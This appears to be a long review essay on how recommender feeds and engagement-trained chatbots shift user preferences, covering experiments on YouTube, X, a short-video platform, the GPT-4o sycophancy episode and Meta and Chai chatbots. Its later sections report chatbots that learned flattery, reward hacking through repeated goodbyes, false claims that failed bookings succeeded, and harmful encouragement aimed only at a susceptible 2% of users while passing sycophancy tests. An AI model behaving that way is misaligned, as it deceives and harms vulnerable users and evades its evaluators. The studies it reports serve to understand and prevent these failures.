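*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes that companies estimate how a new recommender would change users' preferences before releasing it. Engineers first train a model on past recommendations and choices to predict how preferences tend to shift. They then use it to simulate the same users with the new recommender. They compare the predicted shifts with a range they consider safe, and can retrain the recommender with a penalty for shifts outside that range.

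As reference points for the safe range, the researchers used a user's original preferences and the preferences the user would develop with a random feed. They tested the method on simulated users whose preferences drifted towards whatever they expected the feed to offer. The table shows how much users valued what they chose, judged by three sets of preferences.

| Judged by | One-step system | Long-horizon system | Long-horizon system with penalty |
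|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Original preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences with a random feed | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon system did best by the usual standard (first row), scoring 31% higher than the system that considered only the next step. But it changed people's preferences so much that what they chose was worth nothing by their original preferences. The one-step system shifted preferences in the same direction, but less. The penalty prevented most of the shift but lowered the first-row score by about 30%, which a company might be reluctant to accept.

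These figures are based on perfect knowledge of how preferences change. When the researchers relied on the model's estimates instead, the long-horizon system looked less harmful than it was, scoring 1.28 by original preferences rather than −0.08. The estimates still ranked the systems with and without the penalty correctly.

All of these results come from simulations, and Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose conditions in which a long-horizon system would manipulate its users. The method also requires an assumption about how choices reflect preferences. If people often click on impulse, as in the two-selves model, the method could wrongly treat those impulses as preferences to protect.

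Choosing the safe range is just as difficult. Kasirzadeh and Evans object to relying on a fixed record of preferences, because someone who becomes interested in politics for their own reasons would keep getting the old mix. A random feed is an odd standard for how preferences develop naturally, since hardly anyone discovers new interests that way. A penalty based on it could also stop a recommender from introducing people to opera. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will penalise some harmless changes. They suggest treating a large predicted shift in preferences as a reason to investigate a recommender further before releasing it.

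## Have changes in what people want been measured?

To find out whether recommendations change real people's tastes, researchers have to vary the recommendations people get and measure how they respond, because simulations and automated accounts cannot show this. These experiments have found mostly modest effects on prices, opinions and viewing habits. It is much less clear that any of them showed that people's preferences changed.

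### Invented star ratings

Some of the clearest effects come from laboratory experiments. *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2013) studied anchoring, in which people's judgements shift towards a number they have just seen. When the researchers altered a system's predicted ratings, people's own ratings moved in the same direction.

The same team then tested whether these judgements also affected what people would pay. In *Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers’ Willingness to Pay*, they asked participants how much they would pay for digital songs. The researchers' own article about the work, which Low (2018) reposted on a blog, says that 169 college students took part in three experiments. In the first, the researchers gave some songs random ratings of one to five stars, which the students believed a recommender had predicted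 from their past preferences.

Students could listen to a sample before they named a price. Even so, each extra star raised the price by 10% to 15%, according to the University of Minnesota's Carlson School. If these increases add up, a student would pay 40% to 60% more for a five-star song than for the same song with one star.

This may be a change in belief rather than taste. Someone who thinks a system knows their preferences has a reason to trust it, especially after hearing only a short sample. *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (2022), a field experiment on a film platform, tried to separate the effect of the information in a recommendation from the effect of drawing attention to a film. Recommendations raised consumption more than exposure alone could explain.

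A single session also can't show whether an effect lasts. In *Do Social Explanations Work?* (2013), people saw musical artists alongside explanations such as the artist's overall popularity or how many of their friends liked the artist, and rated how likely they were to listen. A few days later, they rated the music itself. The explanation they had seen made no significant difference to these later ratings, which had a correlation of only 0.17 with the first ones. This is an indirect test because the study used explanations rather than invented scores, but it suggests that hearing the music can override much of a first impression.

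### A copy of YouTube

Unlike the students in the song experiments, participants in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) chose what to play next. They used a site built to look like YouTube, with real YouTube videos about gun control or the minimum wage. They answered a survey, came back a week later to watch up to five videos, and then answered another survey. On average, they spent 23 minutes on the site.

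Three experiments in 2021 and 2022, which provided data on 6,044 Americans, varied the recommendations on a video site. After each video, the site offered four more. For a randomly chosen group, three of the four took the same side as the video they had just watched. For everyone else, the four were split evenly between the two sides.

The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. The liberal share of videos chosen rose by six percentage points among liberals and fell by 12 among conservatives. The recommendations also changed how long some people stayed on the site. In one experiment, moderates who had started with a liberal video stayed 7.3 minutes longer if they got slanted recommendations. In another, moderates who had started with a conservative video left 4.9 minutes earlier if they got them.

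Opinions moved much less. Liu and colleagues scored them from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), and their experiments could reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04. Most comparisons showed no significant effect. The two exceptions were in the third experiment, where slanted recommendations moved conservatives 0.03 in the conservative direction and moderates who had started with a conservative video 0.05 in the same direction. A shift of 0.04 is equivalent to 16% of people moving one step on every five-point question.

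The survey was probably sensitive enough to detect changes in opinion. Among moderates who got slanted recommendations, those who started with a conservative video ended up with slightly more conservative opinions than those who started with a liberal one. So the videos could persuade people at least a little, even though the mix of recommendations mostly didn't.

A fourth experiment, with 1,032 people in 2024, tested the "rabbit hole" theory that feeds radicalise people by showing them increasingly extreme material. This time participants could not choose what to watch, and saw a fixed sequence of videos about the minimum wage that either became more extreme or stayed at the same level. The shift to more extreme videos had no detectable effect on participants' opinions. But nearly 90% of participants said they had learned something new, so the videos may have changed some of their beliefs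 without changing their position on the policy.

Liu and colleagues defend the 23-minute exposure as long by the standards of the field. In a decade of comparable experiments in the journal that published theirs, the median exposure was 101 seconds, and many of those experiments found strong effects. That is a good answer to the objection that brief exposure can't change opinions, but we can't infer much from it about someone who has used YouTube every evening for five years. The site used in the experiment also didn't personalise its recommendations, and both groups saw only videos about a single political issue.

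### Turning X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier and colleagues tested a much longer exposure on a real platform. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned active American users of X to its algorithmic or chronological feed and paid them to stick to it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who completed the study, 76% had previously been using the algorithmic feed, which is X's default, and 24% the chronological one. Because the assignment was random, the researchers could measure the effect of turning the algorithm off for the first group and on for the second.

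| | Stayed chronological | Algorithm turned on | Stayed algorithmic | Algorithm turned off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy priorities shared with Republicans | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Follow a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

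People who had the algorithm turned on became more conservative on current issues. On a measure that combined all the questions about policy and political news, they moved by 0.12 standard deviations, enough to take an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. Their engagement rose by 0.14 standard deviations. Turning the algorithm off had no significant effect on political views or engagement. Neither change detectably affected party loyalty, hostility towards the other party or wellbeing.

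Turning the algorithm off had little effect, and a small sample can't explain why, since this part of the experiment had three times as many people as the part that tested turning it on. If turning it off had reversed the effect of turning it on, the combined measure would have fallen by about 0.12. Instead, it rose by an estimated 0.02, and the published figures imply a margin of error of about 0.04.

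Gauthier and colleagues suggest that whom people follow explains the result. The algorithm showed people more posts from political activists and 58% fewer from news organisations than the chronological feed did. People who had it turned on began to follow more accounts run by conservative activists. Posts from those accounts also appear in the chronological feed, so somebody who later turned the algorithm off would still see them.

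The researchers checked this in the chronological feeds of participants who had installed a browser extension. Among people who had started on the chronological feed, those who then spent seven weeks with the algorithm had 60% more posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than those who did not. The feeds of people who had the algorithm turned off did not change significantly.

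This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't fully test it, because no participant had the algorithm turned on and then off again. The asymmetry comes from comparing two groups who had chosen different feeds. Those on the chronological feed were older, more educated and more likely to use X for serious news. Adjusting for these differences did not remove the asymmetry, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that an unmeasured trait, such as a desire for control, could lead people both to choose the chronological feed and to react differently to the algorithm.

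If the explanation is right, X is a real example of the problem Lum and Lazovich simulated, in which past recommendations carry over into the chronological feed. The same carry-over may explain why researchers found no detectable effect on political attitudes when they switched Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds in 2020.

None of this establishes that people's preferences changed. X's algorithm changed which accounts people followed and their opinions about current events, but both can change while what someone enjoys reading stays the same. Similarly, in Brady's Bluesky experiment, eight weeks of engagement ranking changed how people saw their network but barely changed what they did.

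### A campaign that taught the recommender

Even a lasting change in what people watch may not mean that their tastes have changed. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, found a lasting change in viewing on one of China's largest short-video platforms, and argue that it came mostly from a change in the recommender rather than in viewers' tastes.

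For about a week in 2022, the platform ran a campaign to persuade people to go to bed. It had 28 celebrities record short, friendly videos reminding users that it was late. It ranked these videos higher between 1 a.m. and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of users, until each had received one. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. About 18% of the users in the campaign group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the others.

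The campaign backfired. During that week, late-night use was 14.75% higher in the group with the campaign, and total use was 2.18% higher. The platform then stopped promoting the reminders, but late-night use was still 6.9% higher the following week and 3.6% higher in the eighth week. Total use stayed just under 1% higher for six weeks, after which the difference was no longer detectable.

Luo and colleagues explain this with a model in which the viewer's taste is fixed. Let θ be the share of celebrity-style content that would suit a viewer best and λ the share they get. How well the feed suits them is:

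match = 1 − (θ − λ)²

Suppose θ is 0.9 but the system's estimate is 0.5, so it sets λ to 0.5 and the match is 0.84. Changing the feed has drawbacks, so the system does it only if its estimate of θ moves by more than, say, 0.1. A normal week provides little information about content the viewer rarely sees. If it closes a tenth of the gap between the estimate and θ, the estimate rises by 0.04 and the feed stays the same. If the campaign closes half the gap, the estimate rises by 0.2, λ becomes 0.7 and the match improves to 0.96. The viewer watches more from then on, although θ has not changed.

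To separate this from a change in taste, the researchers split viewing into two parts:

videos played = videos recommended × share of recommendations played

The recommender controls the first part, and the second shows how viewers respond. Both changed. In the eight weeks after the campaign, the share of recommendations going to games was 3.9% larger than in the comparison group, and the share going to books was 2.4% smaller. Categories generally gained more if their videos had often appeared in the same feeds as celebrity entertainment before the campaign.

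People also became more likely to play the videos the platform recommended in almost every category. This increase was not significantly related to how close a category was to celebrity entertainment. It should have been largest in the closest categories if the reminders had given people a taste for celebrities or had worked as advertisements for them. Luo and colleagues conclude that the recommender had become better at picking videos within each category.

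They can't rule out that the reminders made people more attached to the platform as a whole, and so more willing to watch videos of every kind. Their best argument against this is that time spent on live streams, which the short-video recommender does not select, did not change. They also point out that the campaign changed at most one of the roughly 400 videos a typical user gets in a day, which seems too little to create an attachment. But it also seems very little for a recommender to learn so much from. They estimate that people who received a reminder because of the campaign used the app almost twice as much late at night that week, which is hard to believe whether the cause was attachment or the recommender.

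Other details fit the learning explanation less well. The share of recommendations going to celebrity entertainment itself rose only 0.6% after the campaign, far less than the share for games. The researchers report that celebrity recommendations increased most for people who had previously received a moderate number of them, as their model predicts, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

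Habit is another possible explanation. Some people may have got used to staying up, which would fit the finding that the effect on late-night use outlasted the effect on total use. Luo and colleagues reply that habit would repeat people's old viewing patterns, not change the mix of categories. However, the platform's recommender takes the time of day into account, so people who stay up later could get a different mix even if the system has learned nothing new about their tastes. On balance, the evidence suggests a change in the recommender, but it isn't conclusive.

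### How to read the small effects

Critics of TikTok or Spotify worry that years of recommendations change which videos or songs people enjoy. These experiments provide little evidence about that, because opinions on subjects such as the war in Ukraine are different from tastes in music. The participants in the X experiment were also about 50 years old on average, and teenagers' tastes may be easier to change. To detect a shift in preferences directly, researchers could randomly vary new users' feeds for a year, then let them all choose freely from the same films or albums on a different service.

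Some experiments have lasted longer. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge changed people's feeds for up to six months in 2024, but it too dealt mainly with social media posts around an election. Facebook tested its quality rules for two years and recorded how active people were, but activity can change either because people's tastes change or because the feed gets better or worse.

The small effects may mean that feeds have little power to change people. Liu and colleagues made their recommendations more slanted than YouTube's and still found almost no effect. They also cite an experiment with more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users in which nudges led people to more balanced news but had no detectable effect on their attitudes. Even on X, seven weeks with the algorithm did not change party loyalties.

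The experiments may instead have been too short, or come too late, to detect the main effect. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers behind the X experiment works, suggests that political identities may take much longer to shift than opinions on current issues. Small effects could also build up. If X's algorithm moved opinions by another 0.12 standard deviations every seven weeks, they would shift by about 0.9 standard deviations in a year, a very large change.

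The X data give some reason to doubt that opinions keep moving at that rate. After seven weeks with the algorithm, people gave answers much like those of people who were already using it when the study began. This suggests that the effect appears within weeks and then levels off, though the two groups had chosen different feeds and may have differed from the start.

A small average change can also include large changes in a few people. An average shift of 0.12 standard deviations could mean that everybody moved slightly, or that 6% of people moved by two standard deviations and the rest didn't move at all. Liu and colleagues found no sign that their results varied with age, education, political interest or YouTube use, but they acknowledge that even their samples could have missed a small group of highly susceptible people.

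## What happens when a chatbot is trained on what users reward?

A recommender chooses among existing items, but a chatbot writes new replies for each user, so training it on what users reward changes the replies themselves. This could make the chatbot sycophantic, meaning that it tends to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of ChatGPT within days of releasing it because its replies were too flattering.

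### How a chatbot is tuned

A language model first learns to predict text. Engineers then train it on examples of good replies, and after that with reinforcement learning. In this stage, the model writes replies to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and the engineers adjust the model so that high-scoring replies become more likely. The score is called the reward signal.

People can't score millions of replies, so companies usually train a second model, the reward model, to predict people's judgements. In a standard method, a rater sees two replies to the same prompt and picks the better one. The reward model learns to give every reply a score that fits these choices:

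chance that a rater prefers A to B = 1/(1 + e^(−d))

Here d is A's score minus B's. Jiang and colleagues used the same curve for clicks. Equal scores give each reply a 50% chance of being preferred, and A's chance rises with its lead. The reward model can then score replies that nobody has rated.

The judgements can come from paid raters, who compare replies using written guidelines, or from users, who press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. A thumbs-up is a stated preference, but giving one takes about as much thought as liking a post on Facebook. Companies can also use engagement measures, such as whether someone sends another message, how long the conversation lasts and whether they return the next day.

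Paid raters may favour flattery too. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which 11 models affirmed whichever side of a moral conflict the user took in 48% of cases. The study also found that datasets of human preferences rewarded this kind of behaviour. Researchers disagree about how much sycophancy comes from training on human preferences, since some have found it in models that had only learned to predict text. Feedback from users carries an extra risk. Williams, Carroll and colleagues point out in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) that a model generally has no information about the paid rater who will judge it, but a conversation reveals a lot about the user.

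Companies combine several reward signals and give each a weight, much as they do when ranking a feed. Suppose somebody asks a chatbot about a weak business plan. An honest reply scores 0.8 from raters and 0.3 from users' thumbs ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. The honest reply wins on the raters' scores alone, but the flattering one wins if engineers add the thumbs ratings and give them more than a third as much weight as the raters' scores.

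As with rankers, a measure can influence a chatbot even if the chatbot was never trained on it. This happens when the company releases whichever version brings back the most users.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, which was then ChatGPT's default model for most users. The update combined several changes, including fresher data and new ways of using memory and user feedback. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

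OpenAI's automated tests of the new version generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers, who talk to each version before release, thought its behaviour felt slightly off. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's own guidelines discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk for some time. Despite the testers' doubts, OpenAI released the update because users had responded well to it.

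The user trial was badly suited to catching this mistake, because it measured much the same thing as the new reward signal. If people reward flattery, a more flattering version does better in both training and the trial.

After the release, ChatGPT flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. When one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, it replied that the idea "has potential". That example comes from *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. On the Sunday night, OpenAI changed the instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

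OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Within days, OpenAI published a more specific account, which said that the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the thumbs data had probably amplified the shift. In the business-plan example, too, flattery wins without any change in the raters' judgements. But OpenAI called this an early assessment, and neither account reports a test of the same update without the thumbs signal, so it isn't clear how much of the problem that signal caused.

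The newspaper's account conflicts with OpenAI's on two points. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told the reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss the problem. OpenAI also described the version it restored as more balanced. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, that version dated from late March and was sycophantic too. Going back further, they wrote, would have meant losing improvements in maths, science and coding.

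OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user trials look good. It also said it would give long-term satisfaction much more weight when using feedback. GPT-5, which became the default model in August 2025, was less validating, and some users felt they had lost a friend. When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o in February 2026, 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still used it every day, or about 100,000 people by Fortune's (2026) estimate. Many of them protested, partly because they found the newer model cold. Like the Twitter users who said they wanted to see attacks on their political opponents, these people weren't just reacting on impulse, so asking users for a more considered opinion would not necessarily have removed the demand for an agreeable chatbot.

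### What OpenAI says it optimises

Return visits also helped OpenAI choose which model to release in April. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI hired a company in early 2023 to track how often people used the chatbot each hour, day, week and month, which was controversial among staff at the time. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure. OpenAI tested a handful of candidate versions on users, and four employees said that one stood out because people preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI released that version, though neither the company nor the reporters say that engineers trained it to increase return visits.

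In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI said it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people had done what they came to do. It said it also paid attention to whether they returned daily, weekly or monthly, because this showed that ChatGPT was useful. In the same statement, OpenAI introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions.

Companies have good reason to prefer return visits to minutes spent as a measure. A chatbot that solves a problem in one reply instead of five reduces the time people spend with it, and a company that maximised time would count this as a failure. The two-selves model also implies that a return visit is better evidence of value than a long session, although people can return out of habit or because they misjudge how long they will stay.

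OpenAI also has a commercial interest in return visits. In October 2025 Turley told employees that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year. A business target can affect which version a company releases, even though it isn't a reward signal.

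### Training and testing for engagement

Some companies have tried more directly to keep users talking. Chai Research runs an app where people talk to AI friends, mentors and fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes an early attempt to make these conversations longer. The chatbot wrote four candidate replies to each message, and a reward model picked one, much as a feed ranks candidate posts. The researchers didn't retrain the chatbot itself. They tested three such reward models on separate groups of new users for 30 days and compared the results with those of the same chatbot without a reward model.

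| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users returning on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user will continue the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user will not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward model that lengthened conversations most did the least to bring people back. Asking for a different reply is a sign of dissatisfaction, and avoiding replies that people reject had about twice as much effect on return visits as keeping people talking. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) reports a similar pattern among users of Zo, an older chatbot. Users with the longest sessions tended to have fewer sessions, although this is only a correlation.

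Conversation length is a crude measure in other ways. When Irvine and colleagues added a one-second delay to each reply, conversations became 3% shorter even though the chatbot was no worse. They also assumed that users who talked longer were enjoying themselves, and did not test whether those users were better off.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Meta that used approval instead, measured by the heart that people can attach to a reply from the company's assistant, Meta AI. Only about 0.1% of replies get one. The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts and used it, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety, to train versions of the assistant. They then tested each version on at least a million real prompts.

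| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

The 28% increase is about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 replies, so nearly all replies still got no reaction. The helpfulness score comes from another reward model whose scale has no natural zero, so the fact that it fell is more informative than how far it fell. Replies became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks. The reward model for hearts was also poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones, so it gave the assistant little reward for accuracy.

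The goodbyes are a clear case of a model exploiting a flaw in its reward. People often give a heart as they leave, and in the training data replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The version with the most weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye in reply after reply to someone who was still typing. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Unlike a reward for length, which would prolong conversations, a reward for approval can therefore cut them short.

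Meta also optimises the AI characters that people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, and openly states that its goal is engagement. In *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), Nie, Guan and colleagues describe eight versions that the company released between August 2024 and April 2025. They compared each new version with the existing one in a seven-day test on randomly chosen users. Seven of the eight increased engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth, or how regularly people used the characters, and 19.4% in depth, or how much people used them if they used them at all. Nie and colleagues don't specify whether they measured depth in messages, minutes or something else.

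The main reward in this system came from paid annotators, who picked the more engaging of two replies. A company can therefore use paid raters and still optimise for engagement, depending on what it asks them to judge.

Nie and colleagues decided against using thumbs-up ratings as a direct reward in reinforcement learning. People tended to give them at the end of a conversation, when flattery is common, which reproduced the problem OpenAI had found in ChatGPT. People also tended to reward the final answer and ignore a clarifying question, so the signal favoured wordy replies. Meta instead used predictions of thumbs-up ratings, and of whether the user would reply within ten minutes, as additional scores for selecting training examples.

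Meta's twelfth version shows that too much optimisation can fail even on commercial terms. On prompts from real users, the reward model rated its replies higher than the previous version's in 70.7% of cases, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions. Yet depth fell by 2.9% and breadth barely changed. The engineers had improved the replies' reward-model scores more than their appeal to people, and afterwards they tried to keep the share of higher-rated replies below 65%.

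Over the project, the characters became less likely to refuse harmless requests, and the share of replies that broke their creators' instructions fell from 26.6% in the second version to 5.8% in the eighth. Other abilities declined. The seventh version scored 50.5% on a difficult mathematics test, compared with 68.0% for a standard version of the same model. Nie and colleagues did not measure sycophancy. The share of replies with a positive tone rose from about 45% to 60%, but that could reflect either warmth or flattery.

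Much less is known about other companion apps. Nie and colleagues describe the methods behind Character.AI and Replika, two of the most popular, as opaque.

### Targeting the few who reward bad advice

The company tests report averages, which could hide serious harm to a small group. Williams and colleagues tested this with simulated users. They started with a small version of Meta's Llama that already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users and give feedback. They then repeatedly trained the chatbot on the conversations that got especially good or bad ratings.

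The researchers chose situations where user approval and good advice conflict. In one, users talked about a temptation such as drug use and rated the chatbot higher when it encouraged them. In another, a booking tool failed and the user could not see the error. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot learned to encourage drug use and to claim that failed bookings had succeeded.

In a more realistic test, only 2% of the users seeking therapy-like advice rewarded harmful encouragement, and the rest rewarded sound advice. The chatbot learned to identify the 2% from clues in their background and gave them harmful encouragement, while behaving properly with almost everyone else.

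An example shows why such a small group is enough. Suppose susceptible users approve of harmful advice 90% of the time and sound advice 30% of the time, while other users approve of harmful advice 10% of the time and sound advice 70% of the time. If a chatbot had to treat everyone alike, giving harmful advice would raise its average approval only if more than half of its users were susceptible. But a chatbot that can tell users apart can raise its approval by giving harmful advice only to susceptible users, however few there are. If 2% of users are susceptible, this raises average approval from 69.2% to 70.4%, which would look like a small improvement in a user trial.

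When Williams and colleagues ran standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, chatbots that targeted the 2% scored no worse than the original model, which is a problem for OpenAI's plan to add sycophancy tests. Adding safety examples to the training data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk people out of booking instead.

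None of this shows that a real chatbot targets vulnerable people. The researchers decided in advance that some users would reward bad advice, just as Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote a polarising effect into their simulated news feed. But it is hard to dispute that at least a few real users would do so, and the experiment shows that a chatbot can learn to identify them through training.

### Winning customers, votes and followers

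A company can also train a model to please an audience instead of the person using it. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts about news stories. Each model wrote two versions for each product, candidate or story, and 20 simulated people chose between them. El and Zou trained the model on the winning versions and, in one variant, on the audience's comments too. Another language model checked the models' writing for problems, and the table shows how often it found them before and after training with comments.

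| | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Sales pitches that misrepresent the product | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Election messages with disinformation | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media posts with disinformation | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Social media posts that encourage unsafe behaviour | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

Most of the problems became more common, even though the models had instructions to be truthful. The paper's most striking result is a 188.6% rise in disinformation in Qwen's social media posts, from 1.7% of posts to 4.8%. Llama's posts became more accurate after the same training, so competing for an audience doesn't always make a model less truthful.

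The audiences were simulated, but El and Zou also showed real people pairs of Llama's sales pitches. The participants preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), close to its 55.9% success rate with the simulated customers. The training had made the pitches more persuasive to humans too.

Misrepresentation can't explain most of that gain. Only 2.6% of the trained model's pitches misrepresented the product, so even if every one of them had turned a loss into a win, they would account for less than half of the roughly six-percentage-point improvement. Unless the checking model missed many false claims, a company could reject the misleading pitches and keep most of the benefit, much as Moehring's simulated news ranking kept most of its extra engagement after excluding less credible publishers. But in the booking experiment, a filter that stopped the lies led the chatbot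 to a form of manipulation that was harder to detect.

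## How far does the comparison between feeds and chatbots hold?

Training on approval produces flattery in chatbots, which matters mainly if it does more harm than a polite friend's flattery. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often 11 models take the user's side and then tested how this affects people.

The researchers gave the models three sets of messages. For each set, they counted only the replies that clearly approved or disapproved of what the user had done or planned, and calculated the share that approved. On 3,027 ordinary requests for advice, people approved 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48% higher. The second set was 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who was in the wrong. Readers had voted against the writer of each post, but the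 models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. The third set described harmful acts, such as forging a signature, and the models approved of 47% of them.

The paper's headline figure is that the models affirmed users 49% more often than people did. This appears to mean percentage points, since it is close to the average of 48, 51 and 47. If so, the models affirmed the user in about 87% of the ordinary requests. The Reddit result is weaker evidence of flattery than it may appear, because a model answering at random would side with half of the writers. The earlier finding that models often affirm whichever side of a moral conflict the user takes is better evidence.

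### Why people prefer the flattering version

In the most realistic of three experiments, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot. On a seven-point scale, those with a sycophantic chatbot ended up about one point more convinced that they were in the right than those whose chatbot disapproved of what they had done. They were also half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated the chatbot's replies more highly, trusted it more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. In another experiment, telling people that a reply came from an AI reduced their trust in it but not its influence on them.

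The experiments measured whether people intended to apologise, not whether they did. They also had no neutral chatbot, so the difference between the groups may be partly due to criticism making one group more contrite, not just flattery making the other more stubborn.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did compare a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one. Over three weeks, 1,364 people either had 12 conversations about personal problems with one of three chatbots or had none. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-world social contact at 5.51 out of seven, compared with 5.70 among those who used the neutral one, but they spent no less time with other people. The difference in satisfaction is small, and the researchers deliberately chose topics where uncritical support could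 do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

In a separate test, 500 people tried sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots without knowing which was which. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

A company that chose between versions by ratings, trust or return visits would therefore probably choose the flattering one, much as a ranking by watch time can favour a video only because it is hard to turn off. But flattery is harder to detect. In the two-selves model, people stay on a feed longer than they would wish, so asking them later can expose the problem. Cheng and colleagues' participants, when asked, preferred the flattering replies and often described the chatbot as "objective" or "fair". YouTube's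 remedy of having viewers rate what they watched could make flattery worse if applied to chatbots. Flattery also harms the friend or relative who never gets an apology, and the user's rating doesn't measure that harm.

### Two weeks without AI

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) took AI away from users instead of varying its style. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and were willing to give up AI assistants for $40 a week. Half gave them up for 14 days and half for one day, while a browser extension blocked 36 web addresses of popular assistants.

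Loneliness fell more in the 14-day group, by a tenth of a standard deviation (β = −0.10), enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. The group also reported more in-person contact and social support, but showed no significant difference in emotional state or working time. Two weeks after the experiment, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations among the 442 people who answered a final survey. The 14-day group said they were still using AI less, which may be why the effect lasted.

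Participants mostly used ChatGPT for productivity rather than company. Productivity was the most frequent use reported by 84.4% of them, and relationships and personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the topics in the conversations the researchers collected. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI replaces small requests for help, such as asking a relative for a recipe. In the 14-day group, 7.7% of written answers described asking people for things that participants would otherwise have asked an AI.

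People knew which group they were in, and more of the 14-day group completed the main experiment (86% against 74%), though adjusting for this difference gave similar results. A more important limit for the comparison with feeds is that the experiment varied whether people had AI, not how companies had trained it. Even a scrupulously honest assistant would save someone from having to ask a colleague. To isolate the effect of rewarding engagement in training, researchers would have to give similar users versions of the same chatbot trained with and without that reward.

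### Are people attached or addicted?

Critics often describe both feeds and chatbots as addictive. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a review by Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues of 12 studies of social robots and chatbots. They concluded that people form meaningful bonds with these systems, but that the studies do not establish either true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

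The conclusion depends on strict definitions. In classic attachment theory, a person wants to stay close to an attachment figure, turns to them when upset, relies on them as a base for exploring the world and is distressed by separation. Addiction involves losing control, neglecting other parts of life or carrying on despite harm. *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* likewise uses "dependence" only for cases of impaired control or harm. Someone who asks a chatbot for reassurance every evening may meet none of these conditions.

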